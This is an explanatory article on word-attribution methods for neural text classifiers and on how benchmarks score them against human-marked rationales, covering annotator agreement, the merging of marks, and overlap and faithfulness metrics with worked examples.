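# Testing attribution methods for text classifiers against human-marked evidence

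## What is compared when an explanation is checked against human evidence?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as positive or negative to a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell why they made a particular decision by reading their millions of weights. Attribution methods, which many papers call saliency methods, are meant to explain a decision by scoring each word of the input for how much it contributed. Different methods often give different scores, so researchers need a way to tell which methods are good. In one common test, people mark the words that are evidence for the text's label, and researchers measure how much the method's high-scoring words overlap with the marked ones.

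A classifier might be given the one-line review "the plot is thin but the acting is a delight", whose correct label is positive. It first splits the review into tokens, the units it works on. Here each of the ten words is one token, though many models split rare words into pieces. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The networks tested in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) had 300 numbers per word. From the embeddings, the network computes a raw score for each class, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest probability. If the classifier gives positive a probability of 0.9, an attribution method has to divide the credit for that result among the ten words.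 It might give "delight" a large positive score, "acting" a small positive one, "thin" a negative one, and the rest scores near zero.

Attribution methods of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a model somebody has already trained and leave it unchanged.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

In the formulas below, e_t is the embedding of token t, E is the whole sequence of embeddings, s(E) is the raw score for the positive class, and φ(t) is the attribution score of token t.

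The gradient norm measures how sharply s would change if the embedding of one token moved a little:

φ(t) = ‖∂s/∂e_t‖

The gradient ∂s/∂e_t is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding. The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which reduces the list to a single number that is never negative. "Thin" and "delight" can therefore both get high scores, and the scores don't show that the two words move the prediction in opposite directions.

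Gradient times input keeps the direction. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

φ(t) = e_t · ∂s/∂e_t

The reason for the extra factor is easiest to see in a linear model, where s is a sum of terms w_i x_i, each a weight times an input value. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use this case to distinguish two quantities in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP). The gradient w_i measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the input value, while the product w_i x_i measures how much that value contributed to the output.

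Both formulas fail where the network has saturated. Suppose that s rises with some input value x until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no credit, although without x the score would be 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input Ē, usually embeddings made up entirely of zeros, to the real one:

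φ(t) = (e_t − ē_t) · (1/M) Σ ∂s/∂e_t, with the gradient taken at Ē + (m/M)(E − Ē) for m = 1, …, M

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives 1, so the input gets full credit. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the scores of the real input and the baseline. Poerner and colleagues used M = 50 steps, so one explanation required about fifty gradient computations.

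SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance. Gradients can jump about between inputs that are almost identical, and the resulting maps look noisy. The method adds a little random noise to the embeddings, computes a gradient map for the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages:

φ(t) = (1/n) Σ g_t(E + noise_j), for j = 1, …, n

Here g_t is the score that another gradient method gives to token t. Lyu and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad's maps were originally judged by how readable they were, not by whether they were more faithful to the model.

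Three further methods also run backwards through the network but replace or modify the ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it fed forward. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the real input and a baseline. Guided backpropagation keeps the gradient but discards its negative parts at every ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. If ReLUs are the only nonlinear units in the network, the simplest version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, as Poerner and colleagues note.

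Occlusion needs no gradients. It blanks out one token and records the drop in the score:

φ(t) = s(E) − s(E with e_t replaced by the baseline)

Blanking each token of the example sentence in turn takes eleven runs of the classifier, one for the whole sentence and one for each blank. A variant deletes the token instead. Either way, the classifier scores a text such as "the plot is thin but the acting is a", which is unlike anything in its training data, so part of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar text and not from the loss of "delight".

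LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) blanks out many words at once and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with a different random subset of its words masked.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and note its output.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original sentence.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. The coefficient of each word is its attribution score.

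The original LIME treats a text as a bag of words when sampling, which does not suit networks sensitive to word order. Poerner and colleagues therefore proposed a version that samples sequences of one to six consecutive words, with 3,000 samples per explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The words are the players and the classifier's score is the payout. Imagine that the words enter an empty sentence one at a time, in some order, each in its own position. Then

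φ(t) = the average, over all possible orders, of s(words already in, plus t) − s(words already in)

A computer can go through all 1,024 subsets of ten words, but a typical film review has far too many. The reviews used in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) average 835 tokens. Shapley sampling therefore draws a limited number of random orders and averages over only those.

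Attention weights differ from everything above because the network computes them anyway. A network with an attention layer gives each position t a number u_t and converts these numbers into weights that add up to one:

a_t = exp(u_t) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_n))

The layer then mixes the information from all positions in those proportions, and researchers take a_t as the score of token t. In a model such as BERT, a network from 2018 with many attention layers, they usually take the weights of the last layer, at the special position from which the classifier makes its prediction. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "delight" already contains information from "acting" and "but", so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word "delight" mattered. The weights also weren't designed to measure an effect on the output. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which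 researchers trained a model to guess people's occupations while putting almost no attention on "he" and "she", and the model still used those words.

### Why two methods disagree about one prediction

Suppose a linear classifier has one input value and one weight for each word. "Delight" has a weight of 0.5 and an input value of 4, "thin" has a weight of −1 and an input value of 1, and all other words have a weight of 0. The score is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the prediction is positive. The gradient norm is 1 for "thin" and 0.5 for "delight", so it ranks "thin" first. Gradient times input gives 2 for "delight" and −1 for "thin", so it ranks "delight" first. Occlusion with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same 2 and −1. The gradient norm correctly measures how responsive the score is to each word, and the other methods correctly measure how much each word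 contributes to it. Yet if a human annotator has marked only "delight", the gradient norm will look like the worse method.

The methods that agreed on the linear model give different scores when words interact. Suppose a second classifier outputs 1 if the text contains "acting" or "delight" or both, and 0 otherwise. If a text contains both words, blanking out either one leaves the score at 1 because the other is still there, so occlusion gives both words zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word enters first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. It is hard to say which result is right, because there is no clear way here to separate one word's contribution from the other's. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the term "linearity assumption" for the idea behind all such scores, which is that some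 parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They list it as an assumption that the field makes and say that they do not necessarily endorse it.

Smaller choices add to the variation between methods. A researcher can explain the raw score or the probability, and can reduce a token's gradient to one number by taking its norm, averaging its entries or multiplying it with the embedding. Poerner and colleagues combined the plain and integrated gradients with both outputs and two of these reductions, and counted the eight combinations as separate methods. Atanasova and colleagues print several methods' scores for a single tweet, all computed on the same BERT-type model, and some of the scores directly contradict each other.

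### What people marked, what the model used, what the method reports

A human rationale is the set of tokens in a text that annotators marked as evidence for its label. For the example sentence, it might be "the acting is a delight" or just "delight". "Delight" is also a lexical cue, a word or short phrase that points to a label by itself, here positive. An annotator may well include "the acting" too, although it is not a lexical cue.

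A benchmark built on human rationales therefore involves three things: the words people marked, the words the model used, and the scores the attribution method assigned. Researchers can see the marks and the scores, but they need an attribution method because they can't see which words the model used. An agreement score, which is any number that measures the overlap between attribution scores and reference evidence, compares the method's scores with the human marks and doesn't measure the model's use of the words.

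Researchers usually use agreement with human rationales to measure an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They usually use other tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and seeing how the prediction changes, to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The usual source for these terms is a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who found that many papers confused the two or never specified which one was being tested. They considered this dangerous and gave the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the program reached it.

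The definition of faithfulness is loose because "reasoning process" has no agreed formal meaning for a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation simpler than the model would ever be fully faithful, and they asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition, and most papers defined the word by whichever test they used. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is clear at the extremes. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. People would probably find a list of the words they say they would rely on convincing, even though it would contain no information about the model.

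Between those extremes, the words a person marks, the words the classifier uses and the words the attribution method reports can disagree in more than one way. Poerner and colleagues give a real example from a collection of newsgroup posts that classifiers sort by topic. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts to an electronics group, so it is a useful sign of electronics for a classifier. Their attribution method, LRP, highlighted the name. The human annotator had understandably not marked it, so the method loses credit on an agreement score for what was probably a correct finding.

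An explanation can also match the human marks without showing what decided the prediction. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The classifier predicts negative because of the word "Iran", and would predict positive if the film were about Hawaii. But its developers have trained the part of the system that selects the evidence to imitate human rationales, so it displays "disappointed". The displayed evidence matches the human marks perfectly, although neither includes "Iran".

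A poor match is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the classifier relies on. If the high scores for the example sentence fell on "the" and "a", the method might be wrong, or it might be right about a classifier that had learned an accidental pattern in its training data. Lyu and colleagues describe the same two possibilities, and the agreement score is equally low in both cases.

### From training aid to answer key

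Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko collected the first human rationales to get more out of expensive annotators, not to test explanations. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), they argued that somebody who labels a review as positive has to find reasons for the label anyway, and could highlight them with little extra effort. For a positive review, annotators were to highlight the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie. They did not have to mark everything and could skim the plot summary. One of the three researchers marked up 1,800 film reviews this way.

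The highlights then went into the training of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that learns one weight per word. For each highlighted passage the researchers made a copy of the review with the passage removed, which they called a contrast example. They then added a constraint to the training: the score for the right class had to be higher on the full review x than on the contrast example v, by some margin µ. For a positive review this reads

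w · x − w · v ≥ µ

where w is the list of weights. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The same paper has a less famous result that matters more for what came later. When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the highlighted passages alone, it did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages cut out. Some of that gap may be due to the shortness of the passages. Still, the unmarked text evidently held a good deal that a classifier could use, and any classifier trained on whole reviews was free to use it.

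For about a decade, researchers continued to use rationales only for training. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, followed up with a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues built rationales into a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model that detects short, telling phrases. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey, repeats their claim to have been the first to do so in a neural text classifier. The same year as Zhang's work, Lei and colleagues used "rationale" to mean the words that a model selects before it classifies a text. Both uses persist, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) object to this double use because the word implies that the model has a human kind of intent.

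By 2019, researchers were trying to improve the explanations themselves. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout and colleagues (2019) trained the attention weights of a CNN on human rationales and found that human judges preferred the resulting explanations to those of a CNN with ordinary attention. Later that year, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) released *ERASER*, which put seven existing datasets with human rationales, including the 2007 film reviews, into one format and provided standard measures for scoring explanations against those rationales. They wrote that agreement with human rationales assesses plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words. They proposed separate measures for faithfulness, one of which adapts the 2007 contrast examples by removing the words the model highlighted instead of those the annotator marked.

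In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues tested attribution methods against human-marked evidence, giving every marked token a reference score of 1 and every other token a 0. For large language models, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares the words a model gives as its own evidence with the words people marked.

In 2007, human marks were hints for training a classifier, so a missed passage meant only one hint fewer, and the researchers suspected that less thorough annotation would be more efficient. When the marks are used as an answer key, every word in a missed passage counts as zero, and a method that gives those words high scores is penalized. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller rationales for part of the film reviews. But even a complete set of marks covers only evidence *for* the label.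 In a positive review, an annotator who follows the 2007 instructions will highlight "the acting is a delight" and leave "the plot is thin" unmarked, since a thin plot is no reason to see a film. A classifier that weighs praise against blame uses both phrases, so a gradient norm that correctly gives "thin" a high score will disagree with the key.

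## Who marks the evidence, and how far do annotators agree?

The evidence marked in such a benchmark depends on what the annotators were asked to mark, how thorough they were, and how the researchers merged marks that differed. Few datasets have marks on individual words. In most of the ERASER datasets, the evidence is marked by whole sentence, which is too coarse for judging the scores of single tokens, so studies of attribution methods reuse the same few datasets.

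### What annotators had to mark

The 2007 Movie Reviews collection holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the Internet Movie Database. It leaves out films with middling ratings, but Zaidan and colleagues found that most reviews still mix praise, criticism and description. They asked annotators to mark only enough passages to give "convincing support" for the label. The researcher who marked the main part of the collection highlighted between eight and nine passages per review. Typical passages are "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

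e-SNLI consists of sentence pairs. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). In one pair the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the marks are on "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". As DeYoung and colleagues report, the rules differed by label. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs they could highlight only words in the hypothesis.

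The neutral rule introduces an error into the human-marked evidence. For the premise "a man plays a guitar" and the hypothesis "a man plays a guitar for money", an annotator can mark "for money" but nothing in the premise. A classifier that does the task properly has to check the premise for any sign of payment, so an attribution method loses points for correctly crediting the premise.

Tweet Sentiment Extraction comes from a competition on the data science site Kaggle. It contains about 27,500 tweets, labelled positive, negative or neutral, with the supporting words marked. The averages below are from the test sets of Atanasova and colleagues, and the last column is the ratio of the two before it.

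| Dataset | Tokens per text | Marked tokens per text | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% |
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% |

Other counts differ somewhat. DeYoung and colleagues, who store premise and hypothesis as separate documents, put the share of marked tokens in e-SNLI at 26 to 27%. The share varies far more between datasets than between counts, and this affects how to read any agreement score. A method that ranked tokens at random would put a marked token first in about half of the tweets but in only one of fifteen film reviews. If 40% of the tokens a method highlights are marked, it has done six times as well as chance on the reviews but worse than chance on the tweets.

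The usual dataset for hate speech is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). It has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, according to *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and three annotators judged each post to be hate speech, offensive or normal. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an average of nine marked words per post, excluding normal posts. *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) used two annotators for 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians, and only the 3,500 offensive comments have marks. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers three languages, annotators give each token that indicates hate a 1 and every other token a 0, so a post that is not hateful gets only zeros. Benchmarks of this kind can't test explanations for a "not hateful" verdict because they mark no evidence for it, even though a classifier must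 base that verdict on something too.

A wrong label also makes the marked evidence unreliable, since annotators mark evidence for the label they chose. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues had two researchers review the 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts on which their classifier disagreed with the label. The reviewers found 335 of these labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. Faulty labels are most likely where the classifier and the label disagree, so the share of problematic labels in these posts can't be applied to the whole dataset. But even if every other label is fine, the 335 posts make up 17% of the test sample.

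### Enough evidence, or all of it

Annotators may stop once they have marked enough evidence to support the label convincingly, or they may work through the whole text and mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues call the second kind of marking comprehensive, but "complete" is less ambiguous here because "comprehensiveness" is also the name of a test that deletes highlighted tokens from the classifier's input.

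Two fluent English speakers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, produced exhaustive marks for Movie Reviews. These marks cover 19.10% of tokens in 50 reviews, while the original marks cover 7.45% in 150 validation reviews. The exhaustive marks cover more passages, about twelve per review instead of eight, and longer ones, 12.8 tokens on average instead of 6.6. In a collection of articles on clinical trials, the share of marked tokens rose from 1.4% to 4.5% when medical professionals marked all the evidence. The two sets of Movie Reviews marks cover different reviews and come from different annotators, so the ratios are only rough.

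They are still good enough to show how incomplete marking lowers the score of a correct attribution. Suppose that a review of 1,000 tokens contains 191 tokens of evidence, that the classifier uses all of them, and that an attribution method ranks exactly these 191 at the top. If a hurried annotator marked only 75 of them, the method's precision against those marks is 75/191, or 39%, even though it made no mistakes. A worse method that finds only the most obvious phrases, which a hurried annotator also notices, will score higher.

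Complete marks solve this problem but can give a faithful explanation low recall. A review may praise the acting, the script and the music, while the classifier relies only on the praise for the acting. A faithful explanation then covers only a third of the marked evidence. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) cite a 2020 study by Carton, Rathore and Tan that found this kind of mismatch in actual classifiers. Keeping only the human-marked words did not always preserve the prediction, and removing them did not always change it. Schlegel and colleagues take this as a sign that human marks may not be suitable as ground truth, though they still recommend overlap with such marks as a short-term measure.

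### How often annotators choose the same words

Zaidan and colleagues had four people mark rationales in the same film reviews. Any two annotators gave the same label to 92 to 97% of the reviews, but they agreed much less on the evidence. The annotator who marked the fewest passages highlighted 5.0 per review, and the one who marked the most highlighted 11.4. The researchers counted a passage as shared if the other person's marks overlapped it at all. Even by this generous standard, 40 to 80% of one annotator's passages were shared with another, depending on the pair and on which of the two annotators' passages were counted.

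Much of this disagreement is a difference in thoroughness. Of the passages marked by the annotator who marked the fewest, 91% were also marked by at least one other person. In a few cases, though, two annotators highlighted the same words for opposite labels. For example, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" can be read as praise or as a complaint.

Plain percentages flatter annotators when marks are rare. Two people who each marked 7% of the tokens at random would agree on 87% of them, nearly always because both had left a token unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

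κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random markers. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job with disagreements, and also works for more than two annotators:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | Agreement on marked tokens | Who is compared with whom |
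|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | κ = 0.71 | two hired annotators, each with their majority vote |
| e-SNLI | κ = 0.74 | three annotators, each with their majority vote |
| CoS-E | κ = 0.62 | members of the ERASER team with the existing marks |
| HateXplain | α = 0.46 or 0.49 | three annotators with one another |
| HateBRXplain | α = 0.62 | two annotators with one another |

The kappas are from DeYoung and colleagues, who describe all their datasets as having substantial agreement or better. CoS-E, which Atanasova and colleagues did not use, has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the values are higher than a comparison between annotators would give, because each person's marks are part of the majority vote they are compared with. In Movie Reviews, recall against the majority is 0.99 and precision is 0.69, as one would expect if "majority" means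 the tokens that both annotators marked. Neither annotator could then miss any of those tokens, and about three in ten of the tokens each person marked would be unmarked by the other. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80, but comparing the two annotators directly would give about 0.7 at best.

That kappa also applies only to the annotators who made the complete marks. One researcher made the original marks, which Atanasova and colleagues used, so nobody can calculate agreement for most of them.

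For HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the marks and 0.42 for the labels. Mihaila gives 0.46 and credits it to the paper that introduced the dataset, but does not say whether it is for marks or labels. Either way, 0.46 is well below the 0.62 for the Portuguese comments. Muscato and colleagues also measured the overlap between annotators, as the number of tokens that both marked divided by the number that either marked. The average was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. Many benchmarks count an explanation as a match only if this overlap exceeds 0.5, so the average overlap between English annotators would not count as a match.

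Some of this disagreement probably comes from the subject matter. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of 40 English posts from 1 to 5. One post was a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts that contained no slur, and its highlighted words received plausibility ratings from 1 to 4. The raters also judged whether the highlighted words had influenced the classifier, but they could only guess, so their answers amount to another opinion on plausibility.

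Researchers can raise agreement by giving annotators more guidance. In *X-MuTeST*, agreement was initially between 61 and 80%, and it rose after the annotators attended further guidance sessions and redid their marks. The new marks are more consistent, but it is less clear that they are better, since the annotators may have learned to apply the researchers' idea of what counts as evidence.

### One key from several annotators

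With several sets of marks, researchers have to decide which to score against. Suppose three people mark the review "the plot is thin but the acting is a delight", and none of them marks anything before "the acting":

| | the | acting | is | a | delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
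| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The majority key contains the words that at least two of the three annotators marked. The union contains every word that any of them marked. The soft key records the share of annotators who marked each word, so it shows that all three marked "delight" and only one marked "the".

An attribution method that highlights "acting" and "delight" matches the majority key exactly. The same explanation of the same classifier shares only two of five tokens with the union key, an overlap of 0.4, so it counts as a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5.

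With two annotators, as in HateBRXplain, a majority vote can't decide whether to keep a word that only one of them marked. Researchers can keep all such words, which makes the key the union of both annotators' marks, or drop them and keep only the words both marked. Merging can also combine evidence for different labels. Muscato and colleagues print a post about immigration that two annotators labelled hate speech and a third labelled merely offensive. The third also marked the word "idiot", which the other two did not. A majority vote discards that word, although it may well be the reason for the third annotator's label.

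### What the choice of key did to the scores

Muscato and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier on differently merged marks to see how much the merging method matters. The versions included majority, union and soft marks, and a "random" version made of randomly sampled tokens. The classifiers were English and Portuguese BERT models, which are small by 2026 standards but comparable with earlier work on these datasets.

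The researchers used two training procedures. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human marks before it learns to classify. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the model on the marks and the classification task together, with a penalty when its attention weights stray from the marks. The researchers tested those attention weights as explanations, and they acknowledge that the results may not hold for gradients, LIME or Shapley values.

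The table shows selected results. IOU F1 and token F1 measure how well the highlighted words match the marked ones, while AUPRC measures the quality of the ranking of all words. Higher is better for all three.

| Training and marks | English: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Portuguese: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
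| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

The English MRP rows are the most troubling. Going from majority to union marks more than tripled IOU F1 but cut AUPRC to a third, so the explanations became more plausible by one metric and less plausible by the other.

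Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer marks generally give better results, but their numbers support this only in part. In English, the soft version of SRA has the highest token F1 and AUPRC of all the models. In Portuguese, SRA with plain majority marks scores highest on all three measures, and by a wide margin on IOU F1. Perhaps a majority vote discards less information when annotators agree more. Oddly, the model with the highest IOU F1 in English was trained on randomly sampled tokens. Its lead over majority marks is only 0.018, and the researchers used one fixed random seed, so this may be chance. Even so, one would expect random marks to make performance noticeably worse.

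Faithfulness scores also varied with the type of marks used. For the English SRA model, soft comprehensiveness was 0.442 with majority marks, 0.509 with union marks and 0.386 with soft marks. This measure weakens each word in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting it.

The paper also reports how the measures correlate across trained models, using each model's average scores as one data point. There are ten models in English and nine in Portuguese. In English, IOU F1 correlates with AUPRC at 0.01, token F1 with AUPRC at 0.50, and AUPRC with soft comprehensiveness at −0.28. In Portuguese, the same three correlations are 0.35, 0.65 and −0.12. Because the data points are models rather than texts, these figures don't show, for instance, that an explanation which matches the marks on one post tends to be less faithful on that post.

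Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.62 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.01, from −0.19 to 0.86 for 0.50, and from −0.77 to 0.42 for −0.28. The models are not independent, since nine of the ten are variants of two training procedures. The negative sign on the last correlation is therefore not evidence that plausible explanations are less faithful. The MRP models provide stronger evidence against treating IOU F1 and AUPRC as interchangeable, because the two metrics moved sharply in opposite directions for those models.

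### Marks drafted by a language model

Human marks are expensive, and many standard datasets have none. Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, to mark two of these datasets, SST-2 and CoLA. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labeled by sentiment, and CoLA contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Mihaila chose Claude after comparing several language models' marks with the human marks in HateXplain, and refined the prompts with 30 hand-marked examples per dataset. Claude then predicted the label of each training sentence and highlighted the words that justified it. Mihaila kept only the sentences that Claude labeled correctly, which probably removed many of the harder ones.

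In validation, the best prompt for SST-2 reached a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.58, so about four in ten of the words Claude highlighted were not in the reference marks.

People's role in marking the test sentences, which supply the answer key, is less certain. Mihaila writes in the main text that two people annotated these sentences independently, but in the appendix that they verified marks the language model had drafted, for 195 sentences from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. Mihaila attributes the higher value to obvious sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which probably explain part of the difference.

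But if the appendix is right, the two people started from the same draft. Every word whose marking they both left unchanged counts as agreement, even if neither would have marked it without the draft. The alpha of 0.84 between the two checkers therefore can't be compared with the 0.49 between HateXplain annotators who worked from scratch, and it can't show how closely the marks match what people would have chosen unaided.

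The same draft can also bias a comparison between methods. Mihaila's attribution method is a small network that learns from marked examples. Before it was tested on SST-2, it had trained on HateXplain and on CoLA sentences that Claude had marked. If Claude tends to mark certain kinds of text, such as long phrases, that tendency could appear in both the training examples and the answer key. This would give the network an advantage over LIME and integrated gradients, which don't learn from marked examples.

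## How are agreement and faithfulness measured?

Researchers need a metric to turn a method's scores and a set of human-marked words into one number. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed metrics for all kinds of explanations in *Unifying VXAI*. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Benchmarks for text classifiers mostly rely on a few of these.

Suppose people marked "acting is a delight" in the example review, and an attribution method gave the ten words the scores below, shown without their signs for now. The last column shows what share of the words down to that rank are marked.

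| Rank | Word | Score | Marked? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delight | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | thin | 0.6 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | acting | 0.5 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | but | 0.4 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | plot | 0.2 | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | a | 0.15 | yes | 3/6 |
| 7 | is (the second) | 0.1 | yes | 4/7 |
| 8–10 | the, is, the | below 0.1 | no | |

### Matching words and matching phrases

The simplest measures need a yes or no for each word, so researchers keep the K highest-scoring tokens and ignore the rest. With K = 4, the explanation consists of "delight", "thin", "acting" and "but". Token precision is the share of these tokens that people marked, which is 2 of 4. Token recall is the share of the marked tokens that made it into the explanation, also 2 of 4. Token F1 combines them:

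F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.5.

IOU F1 compares passages using intersection over union (IOU), the number of tokens that two passages share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match if its IOU with a marked passage is above 0.5, then calculate F1 as before, but over passages. The top four words form three passages, "thin but", "acting" and "delight". The only marked passage has four tokens, so "acting" and "delight" each have an IOU of 1/4 with it, and "thin but" has 0. None of these is above 0.5, so IOU F1 is 0.

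Measures with similar names can differ. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software library for running and scoring attribution methods, computes a plain IOU over all tokens, without passages or a threshold. The example has two shared tokens and six in the union, so its plain IOU is 0.33.

Methods that give high scores to unbroken runs of tokens have an advantage on IOU F1. When Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) tested occlusion on film reviews in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, they masked five tokens at a time because the smoother scores gave a higher IOU F1.

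### Scoring the whole ranking

Average precision doesn't require a choice of K. It takes the precision at the rank of each marked word and averages these values:

AP = (1/m) Σ P(r_i), for i = 1, …, m

where m is the number of marked tokens, r_i is the rank of the i-th marked token, and P(r_i) is the precision down to that rank. For the example, this is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.68. A ranking with all four marked words at the top would score 1. Mean average precision (MAP), which Atanasova and colleagues use, is the mean of this value over all texts.

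DeYoung and colleagues chose AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to score rankings. The curve plots precision against recall at each step as a threshold moves down through the scores. Average precision calculates the area as a sum of rectangles. Joining the points with straight lines instead gives 0.64 for the example, so two programs can report different areas for the same ranking.

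The pointing game considers only the top-ranked token. If people marked that token, the text counts as a hit, and the score is the share of texts that are hits. Ranking "delight" first scores a hit, and would still do so if "acting", "is" and "a" came last.

### Removing the highlighted words

Faithfulness tests run the classifier again on an altered text. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the K highest-scoring tokens. Then

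comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review. Without the top four words, the text is "the plot is the is a", and the probability falls to 0.55. With only the top four, the text is "thin but acting delight", and the probability is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

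High comprehensiveness suggests that the classifier relied on the removed words, and low sufficiency suggests that the remaining words were nearly enough for its prediction. Both values can be negative, since the classifier may become more confident after words are removed. Another problem is that both depend on how the classifier handles text fragments.

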